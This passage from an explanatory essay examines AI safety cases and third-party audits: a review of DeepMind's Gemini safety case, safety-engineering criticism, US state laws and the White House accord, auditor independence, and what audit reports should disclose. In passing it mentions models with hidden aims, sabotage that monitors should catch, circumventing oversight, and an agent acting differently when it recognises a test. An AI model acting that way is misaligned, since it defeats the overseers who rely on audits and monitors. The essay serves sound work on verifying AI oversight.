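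The reviewers worked mostly from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind. They did not have the company's hazard analysis or a description of its oversight arrangements, if these exist. None of the steps they list involved testing Gemini. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

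Their review therefore gives good reason to doubt that the published argument justifies wide use of the model. It doesn't show that the model is unsafe, and DeepMind may have unpublished evidence against some of the objections. The reviewers praised the company for making its argument explicit enough to criticise, and they see the gaps as typical of the field.

Nobody knows what share of real flaws this kind of review finds, either. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, which helps counter the bias of people defending their own work but could also produce false alarms. Someone could measure both the share of flaws found and the rate of false alarms by planting flaws in safety cases.

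### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI borrow the name and reputation of an engineering practice but leave out much of it. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin to design a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, estimate the risks and change the design to reduce them. AI developers mostly begin their safety cases after training and argue that testing has found nothing alarming.

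They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development. Test flights are only one part of the evidence. They also criticise a published AI template that gives evidence for the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. They worry that such documents will become "paper safety", written to confirm a decision a company has already made.

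Feakins and colleagues argue that the old methods can be applied to AI, even though AI is new, since basic steps such as identifying hazards don't depend on the technology. That seems right, because the DeepMind reviewers found plausible routes to harm simply by asking where Google might use the model.

The reply is stronger for design decisions, because nobody yet knows which training steps prevent hidden aims. A record of how a developer trained a model could still help with some hazards, for example by showing that the developer removed weapon-making instructions from the training data.

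Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. On this point, the two sides seem to disagree more about whether the term "safety case" helps than about what developers should do.

### What laws and pledges require

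By December 2026, three US states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and six companies had made a joint voluntary pledge:

| Law or pledge | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No mandatory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No mandatory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | A yearly audit of whether the company complies with the law |
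| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | An assessment of whether safety controls work as intended |

The state laws follow a common template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the laws' shared definition of a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. This definition is clearer than the "severe harm" in DeepMind's safety case. The laws use it to define what companies must plan for, but they don't require anyone to verify that a model poses no such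 risk.

California's law takes the approach Ziosi (2026) describes in *Trust but Verify*, which is to trust companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they report. Ziosi and others consider the law a critical first step and think California will need a stronger system for evaluating models. At present, the law mainly produces evidence about what companies say they do.

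Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed the first US law to require audits of these developers. The governor signed it despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, and $3 million for later ones, less than 0.6%.

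The Illinois auditor has to judge the company's conduct, specifically whether it has "substantially complied" with the law. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company could pass even if the tests it promises in its framework would detect few dangerous models.

An audit may address some questions about substance indirectly. The Illinois General Assembly's final bill, *SB0315*, requires a company's framework to cover the use of third parties to assess how well its safeguards work. The enacted text, *Public Act 104-0538*, also mentions risks from a model that circumvents oversight. A company could meet these requirements with rigorous tests or weak ones. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the people in charge of them have enough authority.

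President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord on September 29, 2026. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

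According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside party is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This could be a more substantive check than the Illinois audit if, for example, the auditor replays known cases of sabotage and counts how many a company's monitor catches. But an auditor could also report that the monitor is operating as intended after confirming only that it is switched on and that someone reads its alerts. The accord doesn't specify which kind of check the companies promised.

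On December 3, the White House announced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. This order is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

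### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accord does not define "independent". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no auditor qualifications, testing methods or duty to publish results, and that a company can choose and pay its own evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that two companies could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or agreed to leave out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter standards, but readers can confirm the omissions in the accord itself.

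Illinois bars a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the company from making payment depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid a harsh report, even if the report can't affect this year's fee.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal models, watch decisions being made and notice changes between formal audits. When METR assessed OpenAI's monitoring, it found gaps that a reader of public documents would probably have missed.

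Critics fear that embedded evaluators would be captured, meaning they would come to share the company's interests. They would work beside the company's staff every day, depend on them for information and perhaps want a job there later, all of which could make them reluctant to object. Capture is harder to avoid because the field is small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, though the moves are not evidence of bias in the report. Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

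Critics also worry that a company could redact an unwelcome finding. Illinois requires companies to publish their audit reports but allows redactions, and according to Latham & Watkins, the state also receives a redacted copy. If regulators see only that copy, they can't judge whether the redactions were justified. Companies do have good reasons to hide some details, such as an unfixed security flaw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose publishing a shorter version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

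Some states are considering or creating official roles for private verifiers. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them. It also reports that California has passed one measure to develop standards for verifiers and another to bar unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, argues that auditors have a strong incentive to be honest because a scandal can destroy them. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

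The same example also supports the opponents of private verifiers. Arthur Andersen had a great deal to lose and approved the accounts anyway. Opponents argue that when verifiers compete for clients, companies will prefer the lenient ones, and that a verifier's reputation suffers only if someone discovers its failure. A hidden aim in an AI model might go undetected for years.

An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some evidence about outside reviews. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors chosen and paid by factories found 7% of them above the legal limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements found 59% above it. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught only about 12% of the factories over the limit. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central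 fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But it suggests that a licence alone may do little if companies still choose and pay their verifiers. The experiment also depended on an exact property that a second person could measure, the level of smoke. At an AI company, a second auditor could similarly repeat a test of a monitor's recall, but could not check a general opinion that a model is safe in this way.

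The US government may do some of this checking itself. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said that officials won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Either arrangement could provide a check on AI auditors' work, as the repeated measurements did for auditors in Gujarat.

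### What an audit report should disclose

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Desai also asks for clear limitations and important findings. A reader who wants to know how much a pass is worth needs some further details. For the coding agent, an invented report might include these:

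| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The agent never deletes or overwrites a user's file without a matching entry in the permission log |
| Access | Four weeks with the agent, its settings and its logs, but not the model's internals |
| Coverage | Four of the five products that use the agent |
| Recall on known defects | The auditors found the fault in 24 of 30 altered versions (95% interval: 63% to 90%) |
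| False alarms | They objected to 2 of 40 sound versions (95% interval: 1% to 17%) |
| Assumptions | The logs are complete, and the agent did not behave differently because it recognised the test |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, its tools or the permission log |

With these details, a reader can calculate how much a pass lowers the chance of a fault. Suppose there was a 20% chance before the audit that the agent had a fault of this kind. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a pass lowers that chance to 5%. But the auditors skipped one of the five products. If a fault affects only one product and is equally likely to be in any of the five, the auditors would find it only 64% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance to 8.7%.

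The report should also describe the 30 altered versions in enough detail for a reader to judge how closely the alterations resemble faults that might arise naturally. The auditors shouldn't publish the versions themselves or reuse them indefinitely, because a company could then train its agent to pass those particular tests.

Expiry matters because an audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, with automated monitoring to detect the change. A yearly audit on its own could leave customers relying on a report about a model that the company replaced months earlier.

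The Illinois law requires auditors to disclose their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Latham & Watkins' list of the required contents doesn't include recall or false alarms, but an auditor could add them. Auditors who haven't measured their recall should report it as "not measured".
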